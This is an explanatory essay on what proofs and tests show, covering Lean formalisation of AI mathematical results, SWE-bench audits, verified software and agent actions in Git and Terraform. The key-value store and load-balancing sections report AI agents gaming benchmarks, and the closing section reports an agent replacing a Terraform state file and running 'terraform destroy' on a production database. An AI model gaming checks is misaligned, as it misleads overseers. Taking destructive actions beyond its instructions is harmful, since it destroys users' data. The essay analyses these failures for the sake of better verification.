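A program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so it cannot directly check the statement's fidelity to a question a mathematician asked in English. Someone could write a second formal version of the question, and the program might prove the two versions equivalent. But someone would then have to find out whether the second version means the same as the English question, and a third version would raise the same problem. Kallel and El Louadi call this the "grounding regress" and argue that it can end only when a person judges that some formal statement has the right meaning.

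The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that formal verification can relate formal objects only to each other. It can't prove that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, which in Fetzer's case was the behaviour of a physical computer.

The regress shows that no proof can certify fidelity, but people can still gather evidence of it. If two people formalise the same question separately and their versions turn out to be equivalent, a slip is less likely. People can also test a definition on cases they understand. An example in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) shows how useful this is. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler stated that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a cubic cavity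 inside. Mathematicians took about a hundred years to work out which solids the formula was about. Somebody who defines "polyhedron" in Lean today can test the definition on both of these solids in an afternoon.

The regress also doesn't show that a human has to make the final judgement. Venturim and colleagues had language models judge whether Lean statements matched the definitions and theorems in three papers, while a separate program checked whether the proofs were complete. Two people had already agreed on the right label for each of the 98 items. The system matched about 92 per cent of those labels with each of the two models tested.

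The system made different kinds of error depending on the model it used. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17.9 per cent of the items it reported as fully formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, it made no such false acceptances, but it recognised only about half of the items that were fully formalised. If that result held on a larger sample, people could accept the items that GPT-6 Sol passes and read only those it rejects. But only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, and Venturim and colleagues still want a person to confirm each one before anybody relies on it.

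How much a person should check a formal statement depends on what the statement is for. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests models on 492 conjectures about number sequences that an AI agent translated into Lean, and Adamczewski expects that some of the translations are wrong. When he rechecked one model's 147 accepted solutions with Comparator, it rejected the solutions to five conjectures because of a defect in their Lean statements. A few bad statements do little harm in a comparison between models. For the harder Erdős problems, where a solution would be news, Bloom reviewed all the machine-written statements himself.

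### The unit distance problem and Connes's conjecture

Two of OpenAI's results from 2026 were received very differently. In May, one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Most mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster by a fixed power of n.

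On the same day, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a shorter version that they had checked themselves. They called it "digested" and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The result was part of the literature within weeks.

OpenAI's August counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture came with a Lean proof but still ended up in a dispute. The conjecture is about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build a larger object from a group, called its von Neumann algebra, and different groups often produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured that this can't happen for infinite groups with two special properties.

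Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups lack one of the two properties, the "infinite conjugacy class" condition. A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, others found an apparent error in the critique, and the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website. AI systems at other laboratories also produced counterexamples. Some people asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi finished their account on 28 August 2026, the dispute was unresolved, and they knew of no specialist who had read the 223 lines and publicly explained what they mean.

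The kernel accepted the proof, which already rules out much of what the critic claimed. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way, so the groups in the file satisfy the condition as the file defines it. Kallel and El Louadi think an expert would also have to check whether the lemmas about the condition apply to the groups OpenAI constructed, but the kernel rejects any proof that applies a lemma to an object the lemma doesn't cover.

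An expert would still have to check the definitions, including how the file defines the von Neumann algebra of a group and when it counts two algebras as the same. The definition of the other special property, "property (T)", also needs checking, because the file tests it only against spaces from the same "universe" as the group. Universes are the levels into which Lean sorts its objects. Kallel and El Louadi list this restriction as something to check, not as an error.

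They attribute the different receptions to the readers. In May five experts put the proof into a form others could judge, and in August nobody did this for Connes's conjecture. The subject probably mattered too. Most mathematicians can tell whether a formal statement about points and distances is the one Erdős had in mind, but few can do the same for one about von Neumann algebras. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

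### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

An AI result often comes with two proofs, one in ordinary mathematical language and one in Lean. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released both for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proofs show that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can break down in finite time. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the written proof is 166 pages. OpenAI's agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and formalising and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

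Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. Their first example is the school-level theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is ever negative, and asked ChatGPT to turn it into Lean. Nothing required the model to follow the written proof, and it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the new proof, although the written one was still wrong.

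Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the manuscript bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean lemma needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct.

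Given that concession, their objection does not undermine the theorem, but it matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the manuscript or borrow a lemma from it. Anyone who uses the stronger bound relies on the written argument, which needs refereeing like any other. Bastounis and colleagues point out that writing a new manuscript from the Lean proof would not avoid the problem, because somebody would have to check that translation too.

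Resolving the ambiguities in mathematical texts is provably harder, in general, than the halting problem. People may still be able to resolve them in a particular paper, just as they may be able to work out whether a particular program halts.

Such differences may become common. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. In October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts, and according to DeMillo and Lipton only 162 had machine-checked proofs. Kang and Kim note OpenAI's warning that some of the results without a formal proof could have problems.

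### An objection from 1979

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, looking for mistakes, simplifying it, teaching it and using it in other work. The three objected to formal proofs about computer programs, which they thought were too long and tedious for anyone to read. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton raise the same objection to OpenAI's October release. They ask who checks the definitions, who checks the checker, and what use a proof is if nobody can read it.

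They are right about the definitions, though the August files suggest these are a small part of what people would otherwise have to read. DeMillo and Lipton go further and predict that provers will never succeed with truly interesting theorems, because mathematicians keep refining the definitions. That prediction has failed. Computational Complexity reported that Anthropic had fully formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean at the beginning of September.

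They list too many things that a mathematician has to trust: the AI's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the kernel, and the computer the kernel runs on. The kernel checks the proof whatever reasoning led to it, so of the AI's work, only the translation of the statement needs trust. They also present the Collatz case as evidence that independent checkers share blind spots, but de Moura traces it to two unrelated bugs. The September bug that got past nanoda is better evidence for their view.

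DeMillo and Lipton add that one false theorem in a shared library could undermine everything built on it. The danger is real, but rechecking the library with a repaired kernel, or a different one, would expose a proof that depended on a bug in the original kernel.

The strongest objection to machine-checked proofs is that the kernel's verdict is a single bit of information, which gives a student no idea to use elsewhere. The best answer is that people want different things from a proof. The verdict is of little use to a mathematician who hopes to understand prime numbers, but someone deciding whether to rely on a result needs only that bit and a formal statement that correctly expresses the result.

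A formal proof can also go through the social process that DeMillo and Lipton value. The Carleson project had a detailed written plan that non-specialists could follow, and 28 people worked on the formalisation in public for about a year. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and defend its definitions. If the theorem came with a Lean proof, the audience could let the kernel check the steps and spend the whole session on the definitions.

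## What do passing tests show about a program?

A test suite for a function that removes duplicates covers only the lists in it, which are a finite sample of what the specification requires, while a proof can cover every possible list. How much ten passing tests show about all the other lists depends on how the programmer chose the ten.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random from the same source. The program handles each input correctly with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent and n is 300, this is about 4.9 per cent. A program with a failure rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. If all 300 tests pass, statisticians say that the failure rate is below 1 per cent with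 95 per cent confidence.

For other numbers of tests, the bound is roughly 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Three thousand passing tests support a bound of 0.1 per cent, and three million support a bound of one in a million. The approximation is rougher for small numbers of tests. For ten, it gives 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent.

The tester has to know the correct result for each input, and the inputs have to resemble those the program will be given. The ten lists did not meet the second requirement, because equal items were always next to each other in them.

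The bound also assumes that inputs arrive by chance. An ordinary user may never encounter a flaw that affects one input in a billion, but an attacker who knows about it can send that input every time.

Programmers usually choose test inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, such as an empty list or a very long one, rather than drawing them at random. This often finds flaws faster, but it means no simple formula can turn the number of passes into a failure rate.

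### When an AI agent writes the tests

AI agents now write many of the tests as well as the code. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) gave four coding agents 291 specifications in ordinary language and had them write checks. A check had to catch a program that violated the specification and accept programs that satisfied it. The agents missed the violation on 18 to 35 per cent of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15 to 27 per cent. The best agent got both right on only 63 per cent.

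Counting only the violations caught would have made some agents look better than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its false alarm rate was also eight points higher.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes what such tests can miss in a larger program. Agents rewrote `less`, a Unix program for reading text files, and their version had eleven command-line options that did nothing. These remained after four rounds of audit and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything.

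The agents also rewrote `make`, which builds programs from their source code. The new version passed all the tests the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Using it to build real software exposed the missing features, and adding them took about another week. The agents had derived the tests and the program from the same specification, so whatever they overlooked in it was likely to be missing from both.

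### The database that stopped storing data

The 3/n bound also holds only if the program is finished before the tests are drawn. The calculation gives the probability that a program with a fixed failure rate will pass. But an AI agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures and changes the program, repeating this until everything passes.

In the extreme case, the agent could write a program that contains a table of the 300 test inputs and their correct answers. The program would pass every test but might fail on every other input.

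An agent can weaken the bound just by trying many programs, even if it learns nothing from the failures. Suppose it writes 100 programs that each fail on 1 per cent of inputs, and that their flaws are unrelated. Each has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing all 300 tests, but the chance that at least one passes is over 99 per cent. If the agent submits only a program that passed, an overseer who applies the formula will wrongly conclude that its failure rate is probably below 1 per cent.

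Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe a case where such a search went badly wrong. An agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the clients' data. Because the values in the benchmark followed a predictable pattern, the new program kept only a seed, the starting number of that pattern, and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

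A common precaution is to hold back some tests and run them once, after the agent has finished. This would expose a program that had memorised the answers. It might not have exposed the key-value store, which could also have recalculated new values that followed the same pattern. The 3/n bound would then have been correct for the benchmark's inputs but useless to a customer, whose data follow no such pattern.

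An experienced engineer would have known that a database must store what its clients give it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not thought to write this requirement down. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone. It was searching for a faster program that passed the tests, and it found one. Whether training teaches models to look for such shortcuts is a separate question.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

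Tests of ordinary code can also leave out things people care about. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for AI programming, contains 500 problems that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or proposed change. Some tests then check whether the patch fixes the problem, and others check whether it breaks anything that worked before. The model doesn't see any of these tests.

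In an experiment published in March 2026, researchers asked whether the people who run these projects would accept patches that pass the tests. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

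Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. The researchers therefore included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent.

The models' adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The researchers concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

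The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. In these cases the tests missed the kind of fault they were supposed to catch. Other patches worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests weren't meant to check code quality, so these rejections show a specification gap.

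The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

The researchers warn against reading the gap as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems with style. The maintainers couldn't use the projects' automatic checks. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have made the 68 per cent too high and the gap too large. The experiment covered three of the 12 projects. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

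The researchers also estimated that the maintainers' scores were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but they treat this as weak evidence. When they included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Tests that reject correct code

Two audits by OpenAI found many errors in the opposite direction. The first, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4 per cent).

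In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one pylint task import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed because of the other two.

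A model can pass tests by remembering the original solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had introduced the parameter around the version used in the task. Passing this task is therefore evidence that the model remembers the project, and a programmer who doesn't could write a correct patch and still fail.

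OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then found that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation.

For that audit, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each task and judged 249 to be broken. Much of the difference came from tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this to be the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent for the agents. Such false acceptances may be harder to notice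 than false rejections because no failed attempt draws attention to them.

The experiment with the maintainers seems to contradict these audits, but the two used different kinds of samples. The maintainers looked at 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such a sample will contain more tasks whose tests reject correct solutions, because even a good model keeps failing those. The patches in the experiment came from a wider range of tasks and included work by weaker models, whose failures are more often caused by wrong code.

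OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions, while the maintainers judged particular patches. A bad patch that fails a bad test therefore isn't a false rejection in the maintainers' count.

The numbers also don't conflict. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, and one case in a random sample of 27 would be compatible with any rate up to about 19 per cent. The sample was too small to show that false rejections are rare.

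### What a proof about a program adds

Better tests would have avoided many of these errors, but any practical test suite still leaves most inputs untried. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make it affordable to prove programs correct instead. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code, since a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI must then try again.

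One early example is lean-zip, which ten AI agents wrote in Lean together with proofs about it. The program compresses files and restores them. One of its main theorems is that, for every file d smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d.

The number of such files has more than two billion digits, so a test suite could try only a tiny fraction of them, while the theorem covers them all.

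The theorem doesn't cover everything a user might want. It would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, so the agents proved other theorems about the compression format. It deals only with data that the program itself has compressed, while a file from a stranger may contain anything.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested the proofs by having a Claude agent attack the verified code. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. In over 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

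It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads the headers of ZIP archives had no theorems, and a 156-byte file could crash it if the headers listed several exabytes of data. kirancodes compares this bug with findings about CompCert, a verified C compiler. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

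The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs in order to run. When a program requested an amount of memory close to the largest number the computer can represent, the calculation wrapped round, like a car's mileage counter passing its maximum. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and let the program write far more.

A verified program depends on the runtime that executes it, and the proofs about lean-zip assumed that the runtime works. Mathematicians who only want to know whether a theorem is true don't depend on the runtime in this way, because they never run the theorem.

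### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Anthropic and the verification company Theorem went further by proving things about software that people already use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

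All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Programmers write short fuzz tests that pass arbitrary data to a library. A fuzzer tries as many inputs as it can, whereas Claude had to prove that nothing goes wrong on any input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and every input under 64 MB. They show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).

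The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. These libraries were among the most thoroughly tested in the world, so the bugs are good evidence that even very large samples of inputs can miss many bugs.

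A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. An image library could be proved never to crash and still return the wrong picture. To rule this out, somebody has to write down what the right picture is. For some programs, a published standard already specifies much of the correct behavior. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the official description of the format.

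In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind proved a stronger kind of property for the messaging service Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that the agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions. The proof covers one-to-one chats. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proof leaves out, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns secrets from things like a computer's timing or power use.

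### The specification gap and the model gap

Every proof of this kind shows that a program meets a specification, given a model of the environment that describes the machine, the inputs and whatever else the program depends on. The Anthropic proofs, for instance, use a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Krentsel and colleagues write the verdict of a test suite or proof checker as

E(P, R, M) = pass.

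E is the evaluator, P the program, R the written requirements, and M the model of the environment. What people care about is whether P does what they intend, I, in the real world, W. There are three places where the verdict and the wish can come apart:

| Gap | Example | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation gap: E passes P although P breaks R somewhere within M | A bug that appears only on an input nobody tested | Yes |
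| Requirement gap: R differs from I | Nobody wrote that the key-value store must keep its clients' values | No |
| Model gap: M differs from W | The benchmark's values were predictable, while clients' values are not | No |

"Requirement gap" is another name for the specification gap. The two outer gaps can occur separately. For example, Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that had to balance the load among the "experts" of an AI model, the parts that divide its work among themselves. The optimiser improved its score by sending no work to some of the experts. The environment needed no correction, but the objective should have required every expert to get some work.

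A proof that the key-value store met its incomplete requirements would have been useless. Still, an engineer who had to write a theorem about the store would probably have started with something like "for every name and every value, saving the value under that name and then looking up the name returns that value". This would have ruled out the shortcut of regenerating a fixed pattern, because "every value" covers clients' data as well as the benchmark's.

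Writing down the requirements formally can therefore narrow both outer gaps, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that there is no general way to certify that the gaps are closed. People often find it easier to recognise bad behaviour than to state a rule against it. Some learn what they want only from experience. For example, a company might decide that refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund. A proof within the model M also can't show that M includes everything relevant, and a more detailed model would have the same limitation.

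The environment a program runs in also changes after the proof is finished. For example, a program may run correctly until a new graphics driver leaves it less memory than the model assumed.

Tests can close both gaps when the task is small and fixed. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and keeps the last eight bits of the result. A program could test all 65,536 pairs of inputs, and passing every test would amount to a proof. That proof would cover only the arithmetic, and checking whether the circuit overheats would require a different specification and a different model.

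### Is formal verification itself verifiable?

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs of software but distrusts the phrase "formally verified". A test that finds a bug produces a report that anyone can check by running the program again. A mistake in the definitions, the model of the machine or the prover can invalidate a proof, and all three are hard to check.

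Keles wants people to stop talking about "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have verified. In the past, verification took so much work that researchers risked their reputations if they proved something trivial, and others examined the results closely. Now that AI can produce far more proofs than people can review, a buyer learns much less from the label.

A dispute over a cryptography library made by the company Cryspen illustrates the problem. According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which is highly critical of Cryspen, the library's formal specification of the encryption standard ML-KEM contained an error from its first version in August 2024. A proof that the code matched the specification should have failed, but the developers had told the proof tool to assume that step. The project's status page still listed the component as verified. Someone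 who inspected the list of assumptions could have found the missing proof, much as a Lean user can look for `sorryAx`.

Proving properties of compiled code, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind did, reduces what people have to trust. The compiler can have bugs without invalidating the result, and nobody needs a formal model of the programming language. Keles accepts this but points out that people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux, which are both large.

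Another way to reduce the reading is to prove one simple theorem about the whole system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Claude agents verified xv6, a small operating system, and could change the specifications of its parts as they worked. People could check these specifications less carefully, because the final theorem doesn't mention them and the proof checker would reject its proof if they didn't fit together. People still need to read the final theorem and the model of the hardware carefully.

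Keles thinks some software can't be completely specified. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say exactly what an engine should do, but what makes a seat good depends partly on taste. They can still prove that pressing a button never crashes the program, but not that people will find the button where they expect it.

His title is too strong, because people can test a model against the real machine and try a definition on cases they understand, as with Euler's polyhedra. Such evidence is never complete, but it can be good enough to rely on. His advice to name the properties is still sound, and the announcements about OSS-Fuzz and Signal mostly follow it.

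The specification and the model of the program can be less accurate when a proof is used to find bugs than when it is used to show that code is correct. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, agree that the bugs were real but deny that the exercise showed the code to be correct. If the model is slightly wrong, an engineer can still check each suspected bug in the actual program, but there is no such second check for a theorem that there are no bugs.

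### Using tests and proofs together

One advantage of tests over proofs is that they can run on the real machine. A test run this way exercises the compiler, runtime and hardware along with the program, even if nobody has described them correctly. Fuzzing found the bug in Lean's runtime although all the proofs about lean-zip were valid. But a proof covers inputs that fuzzing never reaches.

The people and conditions in a test still have to match those in actual use. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, gives the example of a medical device that patients use themselves. If only trained nurses test it, it may pass and still confuse patients.

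Having more AI agents review the code can catch ordinary mistakes, but if they all read the same requirements and assume the same environment, they may all miss what those requirements and assumptions leave out. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want evidence from the people who will use the program and from how it behaves in use.

For the key-value store, the engineers would add the missing requirement and change the benchmark to use unpredictable values. They would then release the new version to a small group of users and run a monitor that compares each value the store returns with the one the client saved. The monitor can check this because the client's data determine the right answer. If it found a mismatch, the engineers could go back to the previous version before the fault reached everyone else.

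## Why is there no checker for version control and system administration?

The monitor for the key-value store has a saved value to compare with, but nothing on a server determines whether an agent should delete a branch, cancel a job or shut down a database. That depends on facts outside the command, such as who owns the branch and what the person who gave the order meant, so the same command can be right in one context and wrong in another.

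### One command, two results

In Git, a commit is a saved version of a project that records which commit came before it. Git stores a branch as a pointer to its latest commit. When a programmer pushes a branch, Git uploads the new commits to the team's server and moves the server's pointer forward. If the server's branch has commits that the programmer's copy lacks, Git rejects the push, because moving the pointer would drop them from the branch. A forced push (`git push --force`) moves the pointer anyway.

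Programmers routinely force-push to their own branches. Suppose Ana has made six untidy commits on a branch that only she uses, and she combines them into two before asking for a review. The server still has the six old commits, so an ordinary push fails and she forces it. She no longer wants the old commits, and nobody else has seen them.

Suppose Ben force-pushes to a branch he shares with Ana. She added three commits that morning, and his copy doesn't include them. After his push, anyone who downloads the branch from the server gets a version without her commits.

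| Question | Ana's push | Ben's push |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the branch? | Ana | The team |
| Did the owner permit the change? | Yes | Nobody asked |
| Does anyone rely on what it removes? | No | Ana, and everyone who downloads the branch |
| Is there another copy? | It doesn't matter | Probably, on Ana's laptop |
| Can anyone undo it? | Nobody needs to | For a while, if somebody notices |

"Never force a push to a shared branch" is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. If somebody accidentally commits a file of customer records, deleting it in a new commit leaves it in the earlier versions. The team may then agree to rewrite the branch's history and force the push.

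Wilf and colleagues' verifier, v(x, y), takes a specification x and an output y. A verifier for forced pushes would also need the context, c, containing the answers to the five questions. Filling in c is hard, though writing the function v(x, y, c) might be easy. Git records who made each commit, but the team's permission may exist only in a chat message or in somebody's memory. No search can fully establish that nothing depends on the branch, because that is a claim about every possible user. The answers can also change between the check and the push.

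People's instructions to agents also leave out much of what the agent needs to know. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified when it doesn't state the operation, object or scope that an agent would need to act with confidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". It listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on the local machine. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

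### What the existing checks settle

Engineers do have useful mechanical checks for this work. The simplest is the exit code, a number that every command returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. Ana's push and Ben's push both return zero because the server moved its pointer as instructed each time, but that doesn't show whether either push was right. *Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising agents' actions, makes the same point about logs. They may record that an operation succeeded, but they can't establish whether the decision to authorise it was sound under the rules and circumstances at the time.

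Git also checks the integrity of its history. It names each commit with a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the commit's contents and the previous commit's fingerprint. If a disk error changes one letter in an old file, the fingerprint no longer matches, and `git fsck` reports the damage. After Ben's push, every fingerprint still matches, so `git fsck` reports no damage even though the history on the server is not the one the team wanted.

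Git merges two branches automatically when they have changed different parts of a file, but reports a merge conflict and leaves the decision to a person when they have changed the same lines. This check can miss real conflicts and report harmless ones. If one programmer renames a function and another adds a call to the old name in a different file, Git finds no conflict and the merged program breaks. If two programmers each add a name to the end of the same list, Git reports a conflict even though either order would work.

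Many teams therefore run their automated tests on the merged code before they accept it. The tests will catch the renamed function if one of them runs the new call. But if Ben's push removed both a feature Ana had written and its tests, the remaining tests would pass, because they check only the code that is there.

A dry run prints what a command would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that the real command would delete. The list is accurate as long as nothing changes before the real run, but the reader has to know whether anybody needs the files.

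Access rights determine which operations an account may carry out. They work well for blocking whole kinds of action, such as an intern's account deleting the payroll database. They are less useful for telling one deletion from another, because an account that can delete old branches can usually delete current ones too.

A few checks each test one fact about the context. Git's `--force-with-lease` option rejects a forced push if the server's branch has changed since the programmer last downloaded it, which would have stopped Ben. `git branch -d` won't delete a branch whose commits haven't been merged elsewhere. This protects the commits, but a release script that looks for the branch by name could still fail after the branch is deleted. A team can also set its server to reject every forced push to the main branch, but until an administrator lifted that rule, it would also block the legitimate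 push that removes the customer records.

### DataTalks.Club: a clean-up command with the wrong list

DataTalks.Club runs online courses. On 26 February 2026 an AI agent deleted the system behind its course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. The owner, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata.

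The platform ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud, and Grigorev managed it with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. A state file lists the resources Terraform manages. The command `terraform plan` compares this list with a written configuration and prints the changes needed, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` removes everything on the list.

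The deletion happened in several steps:

1. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS and told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add it to the existing Terraform setup. The agent advised keeping the two apart. Sharing the setup would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, so Grigorev went ahead.
2. The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the live platform, and its plan was to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the operation, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
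3. Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those. In the meantime, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the live platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, since this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one at a time. That sounded logical to Grigorev, who let it go ahead.

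The command removed the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The automatic snapshots of the database disappeared with it.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* describes the state file as outdated. It was older than the file it replaced, and it was dangerous because the live platform it listed really existed. With the newer file, the same command would have removed the duplicates. `terraform destroy` removes whatever the state file lists, so a verifier that compared the result with the command's definition would have accepted either result.

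The command violated Grigorev's instruction to delete only the duplicates. A program could have enforced that instruction if it had a reliable list of the duplicates, but compiling the list was part of the job. A dry run of the command would have shown the production database among the resources it would delete. The earlier plan had helped in this way, because Grigorev knew that the platform already existed and could see that the plan made no sense.

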